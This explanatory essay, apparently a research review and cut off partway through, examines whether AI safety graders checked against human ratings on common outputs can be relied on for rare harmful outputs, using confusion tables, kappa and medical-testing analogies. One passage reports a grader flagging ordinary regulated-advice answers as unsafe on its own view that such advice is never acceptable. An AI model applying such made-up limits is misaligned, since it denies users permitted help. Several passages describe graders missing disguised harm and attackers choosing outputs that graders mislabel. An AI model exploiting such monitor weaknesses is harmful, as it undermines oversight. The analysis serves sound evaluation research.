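# Does agreement with humans on common items validate AI graders on rare harmful cases?

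## How AI graders are checked against human ratings

An AI grader is a language model that follows a developer's instructions to label or score another model's output. It is also called an "LLM (large language model) judge" or an "autograder". Researchers use graders to count how often a chatbot gives harmful answers and to compare models on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test prompts. Developers also use graders' scores in training to shape what a model learns to write.

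People trust an AI grader mainly because its labels matched those of human raters on a sample of outputs. That sample may contain few of the outputs that matter most for safety, because seriously harmful answers are a small share of what most models write, and some appear only when a user works hard to get them. Whether agreement on common items carries over to these cases depends on what the usual check measures.

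### What goes into a grader and what comes out

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) follows an earlier survey in treating a grader as a function. Its inputs are the text to assess (one answer, a pair or a list), the criteria and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a label, score or ranking, and can add an explanation or suggestions for improvement.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for twelve South Asian languages, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as a simple grader. GPT-4o receives a prompt and a model's answer, then returns one of four labels (safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous) and a short note. *Chain of Risk* (2026), by Li, Hou and colleagues, uses a more elaborate grader. Its instructions contain twenty safety principles, each with a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical risk). A single call returns a score and a brief reason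 for each principle, but only the scores enter the results.

AI graders are attractive mainly because they save time and money. They also apply the same criteria to every model under test. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, found that in several cases their best grading method matched or beat non-expert human graders using less than a thousandth of the time and money. The human comparison was a small pilot, and the researchers still urge developers to validate graders against domain experts before deployment.

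Because of these advantages, researchers have adopted AI graders quickly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. AI graders appeared in fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025. Human evaluation appeared in 43% of the 2025 papers, and only 16% explicitly validated an AI grader against human evaluation.

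### The usual check

Where researchers do validate a grader, they mostly follow the same steps:

1. They draw a sample from the outputs that the grader is to label. The sample may be random or stratified, with set numbers from each category. It may also be enriched, which means that harmful items are deliberately more common in it than in use.
2. Human raters label the sample, preferably under the same instructions as the grader and without seeing its labels. The result is the human reference. It can come from one rater, a majority or an expert panel.
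3. The researchers compute how often grader and human reference agree, and often compare this with how often the human raters agree with one another.
4. If the figure is high enough, the grader labels everything else alone.

In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of governments and the European Union) asks evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements "on a representative sample". Kim (2026) writes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that researchers typically report an agreement figure and treat it as the justification for replacing human ratings.

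Whether an AI grader passes a check against human ratings can depend on what counts as agreement and which statistic is used. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a grader that reached 0.83 agreement when matching at least one expert was enough, but 0.51 against the majority of experts. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of reports on disasters, the researchers had set a pass mark of 0.7 without naming the statistic. All four of their graders passed when agreement was measured as the share of matching labels, but only one passed after a correction for chance.

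The argument that agreement with humans justifies using an AI grader goes back to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two chatbot answers was better. GPT-4, used as the grader, agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. These results, often quoted as "over 80% agreement", leave out ties. With ties included, GPT-4 matched humans on 66% of votes and humans matched each other on 63%. The votes recorded only preferences, and nobody labelled answers as harmful or harmless. Zheng and colleagues write that their paper "largely neglects safety", though they expected similar methods to work there with a different prompt.

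Safety researchers have since adopted the method, with samples of very different sizes. *Chain of Risk* tested fifteen models on about 41,000 prompts each. Two AI graders scored both the visible reasoning and the final answer, about 1.2 million texts in total. Three people scored 80 of those texts on all twenty principles, giving 1,600 scores per rater. Agreement between graders and humans matched or slightly exceeded agreement between humans. On final answers, for example, graders and humans gave the same 1–5 score 86.7% of the time, compared with 84.3% between humans. Li and colleagues conclude that the graders are "a reliable proxy for human safety judgments".

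The 80 texts were balanced across types of failure, so the raters saw some severe cases, which a small random sample might have missed. But a harmful answer usually breaches only a few of the twenty principles, so many of the 1,600 scores were probably easy. The reported statistics (correlation, exact agreement and a chance-corrected figure) also do not separate missed harm from false alarms.

*IndicSafe* reports a much larger check. Ten models produced 60,000 answers, and eighteen bilingual raters labelled 3,000 of them, stratified by language, model and type of harm. A senior reviewer settled the final labels. Chance-corrected agreement between the grader and humans was 0.64, close to the 0.67 between human raters. Here too, the single figure combines different kinds of disagreement. Some have nothing to do with harm, because the grader's instructions count an appropriate refusal as "safe"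 but also offer "refusal" as a separate label.

### The measures, worked through one case

We need the full table of grader labels against human labels to separate the kinds of error. Said and Sani (2025) give enough figures in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* to rebuild theirs. They gave three models adversarial prompts in English and Hausa, a West African language, and varied whether each request referred to the past, present or future. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the grader, labelled all 1,440 answers, and two experts labelled 270 of them.

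Said and Sani report 234 matching labels, a precision of 94.4%, a "false positive rate" of 3.7% and a "false negative rate" of 9.6%. They tie the last figure to 26 harmful answers that the grader passed. The other 10 of the 36 mismatches were false alarms. Given the precision, those 10 made up 5.6% of the answers the grader flagged, so it flagged about 179 answers, about 169 of them correctly. The other 65 or so matching labels were harmless answers that it passed.

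| | Human reference: harmful | Human reference: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: harmful | 169 (true positives) | 10 (false alarms) | 179 |
| Grader: harmless | 26 (misses) | 65 (true negatives) | 91 |
| Total | 195 | 75 | 270 |

Because the published precision is rounded, the number of true positives could be anywhere from 167 to 170, which hardly changes what follows. This layout is called a confusion table, and all the usual measures are calculated from it, taking the human reference as the truth about which outputs are harmful.

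| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Share of items with the same label from grader and human reference | 234 / 270 | 86.7% |
| Prevalence | Share of all outputs that are truly harmful | 195 / 270 | 72.2% |
| Sensitivity | Share of truly harmful outputs that the grader flags | 169 / 195 | 86.7% |
| Miss rate | One minus sensitivity | 26 / 195 | 13.3% |
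| Specificity | Share of truly harmless outputs that the grader passes | 65 / 75 | 86.7% |
| False alarm rate | One minus specificity | 10 / 75 | 13.3% |
| Precision | Share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful | 169 / 179 | 94.4% |

Sensitivity, specificity and raw agreement are equal here by coincidence, and they can differ widely. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), the grader passed all 105 responses, including three that humans had rated faulty. It agreed with the humans on the other 102, so raw agreement was 97%, but its sensitivity was zero because it missed every faulty response.

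The rebuilt table also shows that the published error rates use the wrong denominator. The 9.6% miss rate is 26 misses divided by all 270 answers, but only the 195 harmful answers could produce a miss. The grader missed 13.3% of those, while Said and Sani describe the result as one violation missed in ten. The gap is wider for false alarms, which were 3.7% of all answers but 13.3% of the harmless ones. This contradicts their comment that the grader is "rarely too strict".

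Dividing the number of missed harmful items by all items understates the miss rate most when harmful items are few. If 1% of a sample were harmful and a grader missed every harmful item, this method would give a "false negative rate" of 1% instead of 100%.

*IndicSafe* contains the same error. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri examined 400 answers more closely and found 33 unsafe ones that the grader had labelled safe. They report this as 8.25% false negatives, which is a share of all 400 answers rather than of the unsafe ones. Across the whole benchmark, the grader labelled 18.7% of answers unsafe. If that share also held among the 400, the grader flagged about 75, 15 of them wrongly and about 60 correctly. It would then have missed about a third of the unsafe answers (33 out of 93). The share among the 400 may have been different, so this is only an indication, but it is far above 8.25%.

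The remaining measure is chance-corrected agreement, most often Cohen's kappa (κ). Two raters who both use one label most of the time will often agree by luck, and kappa removes that part:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the rebuilt table, the humans labelled 72.2% of answers harmful and the grader labelled 66.3% harmful. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, they would match on "harmful" for 0.722 × 0.663 = 47.9% of answers and on "harmless" for 0.278 × 0.337 = 9.4%. Expected agreement is therefore about 57.2%, and κ = (0.867 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) ≈ 0.69. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it allows for more than two raters and missing labels.

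Said and Sani report a κ of 0.692 as the agreement between their two experts. However, a table comparing the grader with human ratings, with 167 true positives and 67 true negatives, also gives exactly 0.692 and fits their other figures. The published κ may therefore measure agreement between the grader and humans, in which case the paper has no figure for agreement between humans to compare it with.

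Both κ and precision depend on prevalence, so neither carries over unchanged from a sample that is 72% harmful to a setting where harm is rare.

### From agreement to reliance

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) contains a typical recent statement of the inference. Agreement between graders and the pooled labels of five experts fell within the range found between pairs of experts, and the paper concludes that this "supports using the judges to score the benchmark at scale". Applied to safety, and with the unstated steps written out, the argument runs as follows:

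- Premise: on a sample of outputs, the grader agrees with the human reference about as well as human raters agree with one another.
- Premise: on those outputs, the human reference is right about what is harmful.
- Premise: in use, the grader misses harmful outputs and flags harmless ones about as often as it did on the sample.
- Premise: the remaining errors do not fall mainly on the outputs where an error does most damage.
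- Conclusion: the grader's labels can stand in for human labels on all outputs, including rare, adversarial and high-stakes ones.

The usual check measures only agreement on the sample. Chehbouni and colleagues class this as evidence of "convergent validity", a social science term for a new measure agreeing with an established one. They point out that such evidence is only as reliable as the established measure, in this case human ratings, and human raters often disagree. In use, the grader's error rate and the kinds of output it gets wrong may change, depending on how those outputs compare with the sample.

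An output can be rare, adversarial, harmful to misgrade, or unlike the items used to check the grader against human ratings. It can have any one of these properties without the others, and each causes a different difficulty for inferring from agreement on common items that a grader is reliable on rare harmful cases. Objections to this inference often fail to distinguish the four properties.

A random sample will contain few rare outputs or none, so nobody knows how well the grader does on them, even though rarity alone doesn't make an output hard to grade. In *Chain of Risk*, one model produced unsafe reasoning followed by a safe-looking answer on 0.02% of prompts, or about eight in 41,000. Human raters can learn more about such cases if someone first finds enough of them.

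Even common outputs can differ in kind from the items on which researchers checked the grader, a difference called distribution shift. One grader in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* had a κ of 0.76 with human labels on reports written by professionals, but only 0.47 on reports written by machines. A check on professional reports alone would have overstated its agreement with humans on machine-written ones.

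An adversarial output here is one that someone chose because the grader mislabels it. Past averages are a poor guide to such cases because a grader may fail on only one ordinary output in a thousand, but an attacker who finds that one can produce it repeatedly. Most published attacks target the model under test and affect the grader only as a side effect. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models comply with requests to breach research ethics, three people audited about 1,000 answers to prompts in five framings. Agreement between graders and humans was lowest for covert requests, as was agreement among the humans. This points more to cases that are hard for everyone than to a weakness specific to graders. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not cover adversarial testing, so its advice about representative samples does not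 settle what a check should contain when someone is trying to defeat the grader.

Finally, even a routine output can contain a harmful error, such as a wrong dose in an ordinary medical answer. Raw agreement and the basic form of κ give that error the same weight as a quibble over tone. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of graders in healthcare and found none that tested severity calibration, broadly whether a grader's scores reflect how serious an error is.

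### The case for the inference

There are still good reasons to rely on agreement. No team of people could have labelled the 1.2 million texts behind *Chain of Risk*, so most of them would have gone unlabelled without a grader. A grader that makes mistakes can also rank models correctly if it makes them at similar rates for each model. Researchers can test that condition, though seldom conclusively. When Said and Sani had GPT-4o regrade 150 answers, it and the original Gemini grader both rated 40% of the answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as safe. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the Gemini grader rated 26% of answers as safe and GPT-4o rated 18% as safe. Said and Sani interpreted this gap as favouritism towards a related model, but it amounts to four answers if the 150 were split evenly among the three models.

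Another argument for trusting graders beyond the checked sample is that developers usually do not train them on it. They give a general-purpose model written instructions, and such models handle many tasks they have never seen. On this view, the sample only confirms that the model has understood the instructions, and there is no special reason to expect it to fail on an unfamiliar item. Models have also improved a great deal since Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the grader applies the instructions as written. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which models used their own reading of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt.

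Severely harmful cases may be blatant, and so easier to grade than the borderline items that lower agreement. Several results fit this argument. In the 2023 study, agreement between GPT-4 and humans rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. In *IndicSafe*, κ was 0.71 for prompts asking for harmful instructions and 0.56 for prompts written to be tricky or ambiguous. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) examines whether models give up a position under attack. Humans and the grader disagreed mostly about partial surrender, and one rarely marked full surrender where the other marked none.

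This counts in the graders' favour, and it means that a mediocre overall κ need not imply poor detection of the worst outputs. But it holds only to the extent that severe harm is also obvious. Said and Sani describe the harm in the 26 harmful answers their grader passed as subtle. Among the answers it did flag, usable detail presented as history was more common than plain instructions without any disclaimer, so the grader evidently caught much of the disguised harm too. Still, dangerous instructions are no less dangerous when presented as history, and a sample in which most of the severe cases are blatant gives little information about the ones that are not.

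## What agreement figures can say about a rare class

Overall agreement is an average, so a small group of items has little influence on it. Sort the items in a sample into groups, such as kinds of harm, and write w for each group's share of the sample and a for the agreement within it. Overall agreement A is then

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

If a grader mislabels everything in a group that makes up a share w of the items and labels the rest correctly, its overall agreement A is still 1 − w. For example, if 10 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, a grader that flags nothing agrees with the human reference on 9,990 outputs, or 99.9%.

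The same sum gives the least agreement that a group can have for a given overall figure. In the worst case all the disagreement falls inside the group, so

agreement within the group ≥ 1 − (1 − A) / w

This minimum is above zero only if the overall rate of disagreement is smaller than the group's share. In *Chain of Risk*, graders and humans gave the same score to 86.7% of final answers, so the graders could have disagreed with humans on every answer in a group that made up 13% of the total. To guarantee 90% agreement on a group that makes up 0.1% of outputs, overall agreement would have to reach 99.99%, far more than human raters usually reach with one another. Real graders' errors seldom all fall in one group, but a high agreement figure alone does not rule this out.

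Correcting for chance agreement reveals the failure of a grader that flags nothing. Its expected agreement is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999, the same as its observed agreement, so its κ is 0. But κ reveals this kind of failure only for the classes used to calculate it. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs are harmful and 20 of those are of one rare, severe kind. A grader that misses all 20 and makes no other mistakes has a κ of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 98%. Sensitivity is also a weighted average over kinds of harm, so the bound applies to it too.

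*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) reports a pilot test of how models handle embedded commands, quotations and conflicting instructions. A grader labelled 54 outputs for safety risk and agreed with Reynolds's labels on 72.2% of them. Answering "no risk" every time would have scored 79.6%, because Reynolds saw risk in only 11 outputs. The grader matched Reynolds's label on none of those 11. Its κ was 0.14, which would be impossible with only two labels, since missing all 11 would then put κ at zero or below. The grader must therefore have given some of the 11 a label other than "no risk", but not the one Reynolds chose. This was one small grader, checked against one person's provisional labels. Reynolds also tested three graders on whether an answer was a partial success, and none identified more than two of eleven cases.

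### One grader in two settings

A hypothetical grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. Researchers first check it on a sample in which half the outputs are harmful. A developer then uses it on outputs where 0.1% are harmful.

| | Balanced sample | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful outputs | 500 | 100 |
| Harmful outputs flagged | 400 | 80 |
| Harmful outputs missed | 100 | 20 |
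| Harmless outputs flagged | 10 | 1,998 |
| Raw agreement | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| κ | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Precision | 98% | 4% |

The grader is equally good at its task in both columns. Raw agreement rises in use because nearly everything is harmless and the grader passes 98% of harmless outputs, but a grader that flagged nothing would score higher, at 99.9%. Precision collapses because the grader flags 2% of a very large harmless group and 80% of a tiny harmful one, which produces about 25 false alarms for every harmful output caught. Estimating the harm rate from the share of outputs flagged would give 2.1%, about twenty times the true figure, although formulas can correct this if human labels supply good estimates of the error rates. For half of the grader's flags to be right, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.08%.

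κ drops because expected agreement rises. In the balanced sample, unrelated labels would match half the time, and the grader closes 78% of the gap between that and perfect agreement. In use, unrelated labels would match on 97.8% of outputs. The grader's 98.0% is barely better.

κ depends on the mix of items as well as on the grader, so neither value is the "true" one. On a common scale reproduced in the textbook page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, the same grader would be rated "good" at 0.78 and "poor" at 0.07. The higher value reflects how well its labels separate the classes when both are common. The lower one reflects what a user would see in practice, a long list of flags that are mostly wrong. A reader who wants to know what share of harmful outputs get through needs the sensitivity, which is 0.80 in both settings and cannot be recovered from κ alone.

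Medical statisticians Feinstein and Cicchetti described this problem in 1990 as two "paradoxes" of κ. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates both with worked tables. The first paradox is that κ can be low even when raw agreement is high. In one table, two raters both answer "yes" on 90 items out of 100 and disagree on the other 10, each saying "yes" to five of them. They agree 90% of the time, but κ is −0.05. The second paradox is that κ can be higher when the raters differ about how common a category is than when they don't. In two tables with 60% agreement, κ was 0.13 when both raters mostly answered "yes" and 0.26 when one leaned towards "yes" and the other towards "no".

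The effect can be large in real data too. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners gave matching yes-or-no ratings on 53 of 60 eyes. Because 52 of the 53 matches were "yes", κ was only 0.18. Rebalancing the matches to 27 "yes" and 26 "no", with everything else unchanged, raised κ to 0.77.

Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement on positive and negative decisions separately. That helps, but the positive figure still falls as harm becomes rarer, because false alarms count against it. For the grader in the table above, it drops from 0.88 to 0.07. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer a single index, the B-statistic, because it stays close to raw agreement when most items belong to one category. For rare harm this is a drawback. By their formula, the grader that flags nothing in 10,000 outputs scores 0.999, but its κ of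 0 describes it much better. A low κ despite high raw agreement can be dismissed as a paradox only if the rare category doesn't matter.

The choice of statistic can also lead a developer to pick the wrong grader. In *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper mainly from Meta, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compared two graders on 1,000 answers, 83 of which violated a safety policy. The first grader missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the second missed 36 and raised 69. Raw agreement is higher for the second grader (90% to 85%), even though it missed more violations, and so is κ when calculated from the published counts (0.42 to 0.38). Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is higher for the first grader (0.81 to 0.75). A grader that flags nothing would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing.

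Their argument concerns comparisons between models. If a grader has the same error rates on two models, the measured difference in their harm rates is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). A grader with higher balanced accuracy therefore preserves more of the difference. In 100,000 simulated cases, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best of three graders for ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 67.5% for raw agreement.

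However, the simulated harm rates ranged from 1% to 50%, and when harm is rarer, the grader's error rates on the two models must be much closer to equal to rank them correctly. Suppose one model produces harmful outputs 0.1% of the time and another 0.2%. With equal error rates, the grader in the table would measure a gap of 0.078 percentage points. If its false alarm rate were 2.0% on the worse model and 2.1% on the better one, that difference alone would reverse the ranking.

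### How many harmful items a check needs

If 0.1% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no harmful outputs. Most samples that do contain any would contain one or two.

A grader that catches every harmful item in a small sample may still have a high miss rate. If its true miss rate is m, it catches all n independent harmful items with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on m is the value at which this probability is 5%. When m is small, this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

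Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug safety researchers use it for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 people and warns that observing no events does not prove a drug harmless. The table below uses the exact formula because the rule is less accurate for the smallest samples.

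| Harmful items tested, all caught | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | Random outputs needed on average at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 10,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 30,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 300,000 |

A developer who wants to show that a grader misses no more than 1% of harmful outputs needs to test it on about 300 harmful items with no misses. If the grader misses one, the developer needs about 470. When misses are more common, the range of plausible miss rates is wider. The grader in Said and Sani's study missed 26 of 195 harmful answers, which is consistent with a true miss rate from about 9% to 19%.

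These numbers apply separately to each group someone wants to draw a conclusion about. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, applies the rule to subgroups by age and sex. The rule applies to kinds of harm in the same way. A check on 300 harmful items spread evenly over ten kinds has 30 of each, so a grader that catches all 300 could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10% on any one kind.

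The items must also be independent. Three hundred rewordings of 30 prompts carry less information than 300 unrelated prompts, since a grader that misreads one version will often misread the rest. Reynolds's 54 outputs came from only 18 test items. After accounting for this, Reynolds could not distinguish the grader's chance-corrected agreement from that of a grader that always gives the same label in four of six families of judgement.

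Specificity is easier to establish because harmless outputs are plentiful, though it still takes a lot of labelling. In the earlier example, half the flags would be right at a false alarm rate of 0.08%. Showing that the rate is below that level takes about 3,750 harmless items with no false alarms.

Few projects can label 300,000 random outputs by hand, so researchers usually enrich the sample with items that are more likely to be harmful. *MUSE* (2026), which describes a platform for safety tests that use more than text, over-sampled rare kinds of answer because a random sample would have consisted mostly of refusals. It notes that raw agreement on such a sample does not represent the population. Sensitivity and specificity from an enriched sample are more useful because readers can combine them with a realistic prevalence to predict precision, assuming both rates stay the same in actual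 use.

### The assumption that no sample size removes

Sensitivity is calculated only from harmful items, so changing their proportion in a sample does not by itself change sensitivity. Collot and colleagues rely on this when they describe sensitivity and specificity as stable across datasets with different class ratios. Sensitivity does stay stable if the harmful items in each dataset are of the same kind. When they differ, as they often do, a grader can have high sensitivity when tested but low sensitivity in use.

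Researchers in diagnostic medicine call this spectrum bias, or the spectrum effect. Ransohoff and Feinstein observed in 1978 that clinical studies could misrepresent a test by including too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains how this happens. Many diseases lie on a continuum, and doctors diagnose them when a quantity such as blood sugar passes a threshold. Every test measures that quantity with some error. People far above the threshold test positive anyway, but a small error can misclassify someone just above it. A test therefore looks more sensitive in a group with many advanced cases than in one with many mild cases. For example, a pregnancy test would seem to work better at an antenatal clinic than among the general public, which includes women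 in the first days of pregnancy.

Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and a specificity of 97% in a study that compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, where 10% have the infection, the same test has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. A doctor who applied the study's figures to the general population would expect 78% of positive results to be correct, but only 50% would be. Adjusting for prevalence does not correct this mistake, because the test's error rates also differ between the two groups.

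The effect is common but not universal. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, in which about one in three showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity. They add that both stay constant if the condition is truly either present or absent and the test is equally likely to misclassify people with and without it, but they consider this rare. Tuberculosis tests are at high risk of such a change in accuracy. According to *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, studies often recruit people who come to a clinic with symptoms, and these people also tend to carry more of the bacteria that the tests detect. Sensitivity may therefore fall substantially when health workers use the same tests to screen whole communities.

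AI outputs also range from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, with many unclear cases in between. An enriched sample of them closely resembles a diagnostic study that recruits sick and healthy people separately. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that such studies tend to include patients whose condition is more clear-cut than in ordinary practice. Researchers who fill a sample with known jailbreaks or with answers that already look dangerous may likewise select unusually clear-cut cases.

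Suppose a grader catches 95% of blatantly harmful outputs and 40% of disguised ones. If nine in ten harmful items in the validation sample are blatant, the grader's sensitivity on that sample is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%. If only one in five harmful outputs is blatant in actual use, its sensitivity in use is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40% = 51%. A larger validation sample with the same mix would estimate the 89.5% more precisely but would not give a better estimate of sensitivity in use.

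A check can also understate a grader's sensitivity if researchers test it on borderline items and the harmful outputs in use are mostly blatant. Whether the check is more likely to overstate or understate sensitivity depends on the model under test. A model trained to refuse obvious requests will plausibly produce few blatantly harmful outputs, so a higher proportion will be subtle, while a model with weak safeguards may produce mostly blatant ones. The same grader could then have a different sensitivity for each model, which also makes comparisons between them less reliable.

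### Evidence that agreement varies with the kind of item

Sensitivity can shift in this way only if a grader does better on some kinds of item than on others. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, looked for such variation by comparing six graders with one another. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered 300 questions that asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people, and 56 questions about violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics. Each grader then answered six yes-or-no questions about every response, including whether it was safe, was a refusal and gave enough warnings. The researchers repeated this with translations into five other languages.

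When the graders judged whether the English responses were safe, their labels matched 92% of the time for the violence group, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60. For the advice group, they matched 74% of the time and alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. The researchers also compared each grader's labels across languages. Two graders each gave the same label 99.9% of the time when judging whether the advice responses were refusals, but with an alpha of 0.00. Almost none of these responses was a refusal, so nearly all the matches were on "no". Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute such results to label imbalance and recommend reporting raw and chance-corrected agreement together.

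One grader, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled most of the advice responses unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give such advice at all. One such grader could be enough to produce a matching rate near the observed 74%. If five graders passed every response and the sixth flagged four in five, their labels would match 73% of the time, averaged over all pairs. Much of the low alpha may therefore reflect disagreement about what "safe" means rather than noise.

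The study had no human reference, so it cannot show which graders were right or what any of them missed. An alpha near zero does not prove that a grader would overlook harm, because it also arises when a sample contains almost no harm to find. However, a closer reading of the labels did produce one finding about sensitivity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed an English response that lacked warnings but labelled its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed that this grader was better at recognising appropriate content than at noticing what was missing. A sample whose harmful items mostly contain forbidden content would not reveal that weakness.

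Researchers who do have human labels can test for uneven errors directly. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose a statistical model that treats each score as a sum of separate influences:

φ = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂(model) + β₃(item) + β₄(grader, item)

Here φ is an underlying continuous score that the statistical model converts into the labels or points that graders give. The term β₁ captures how lenient or strict each grader is overall, β₂ how well each tested model does, and β₃ whether an item tends to get high or low scores from everyone. β₄ captures whether a grader is unusually lenient or strict on a particular item. If a grader were reliable in general but lenient on one kind of harm, its β₄ for those items would differ from the human raters'.

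The method can separate causes of disagreement that a single statistic combines. In a simulated example, graders scored 50 responses to each of four questions, and Krippendorff's alpha came out below zero. The fitted model attributed most of this to humans scoring consistently higher than AI graders. After Dubois and colleagues removed that constant difference, alpha rose substantially, and the β₄ terms showed little sign of disagreement over particular questions. The model also gives an uncertainty range for alpha, which most validation studies report as a single number.

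The shortage of harmful items also limits this method. Estimating β₄ takes repeated responses to the same item, or at least many items of the same kind, and all the examples in the paper use simulated data. The method is Bayesian, meaning that it updates an initial assumption with data, and Dubois and colleagues initially assume that each β₄ is probably near zero. With three or four harmful items, the estimate will stay close to zero, and its range will usually include zero whether or not the grader is biased. The width of the range then matters more than whether it includes zero. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a summary of the method for general readers, states that researchers need to evaluate a grader's reliability "for the specific task at hand". For a rare class, that requires labelled examples of the class.

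### When the inference would be valid

Agreement on a sample can support relying on a grader for rare harmful outputs under these conditions:

1. The researchers report sensitivity on the harmful class, separately for each kind of harm that matters, along with the false alarm rate. An overall figure is enough only if the total disagreement is much smaller than the class in question.
2. The sample contains enough independent harmful items for the miss rate that the user can accept, which means at least 3/m items without a miss for a limit of m.
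3. The harmful items in the sample resemble those met in use. The best basis for this is to draw them at random from the outputs that the grader will label, or with known probabilities, so that researchers can reweight the results. Failing that, the grader must do about equally well on blatant and subtle cases, and researchers can check this only for differences that they have thought to label.
4. The human reference is right about those items. If the raters and the grader overlook the same harm, sensitivity looks high and the harm stays out of every cell of the table where it would count as a miss.
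5. The grader, its instructions and the mix of outputs stay the same after the check, and nobody searches for outputs that the grader mislabels.

More labelling can satisfy the second condition but not the fifth, because an attacker chooses outputs after the check and has no reason to choose ones that resemble the sample.

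## Comparisons with clinicians on suicide risk and medical answers

Clinicians as a group are the most credible human reference for medical harm. One study of how chatbots respond to suicidal users had enough clinician ratings of harmful behaviour to estimate a grader's sensitivity as well as its agreement with clinicians.

The study concerns VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), an automated test from Spring Health, a mental health care company. One language model plays a user who may be suicidal, the chatbot under test replies, and an AI grader rates the finished conversation. According to Spring Health's *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation*, the company began with suicide risk because mistakes there can do the most harm.

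### Agreement and sensitivity in the VERA-MH study

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, simulated 90 conversations, 30 each with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Clinicians wrote ten user profiles, which ranged from no suicide risk to immediate risk and from guarded to open disclosure. Three models each played every profile with each chatbot.

Six licensed clinicians with 8 to 21 years of experience rated the results. After a training phase, three of them independently rated each conversation on five dimensions:

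- **Detects Potential Risk:** does the chatbot notice signs of suicide risk?
- **Confirms Risk:** does it ask clear questions about suicidal thoughts and safety?
- **Guides to Human Care:** does it offer crisis resources and encourage the user to seek help from people?
- **Supportive Conversation:** is it collaborative, without judging the user or reinforcing suicidal thinking?
- **Follows AI Boundaries:** does it acknowledge its limits, and avoid diagnosing the user or describing suicide methods?

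The possible ratings were "Best Practice", "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm", "High Potential for Harm" and, where the user showed no sign of risk, "Not Relevant". The worst problem on a dimension determined its rating. The human reference was the rating that at least two of the three clinicians gave. The AI graders used the same questions and instructions as the clinicians.

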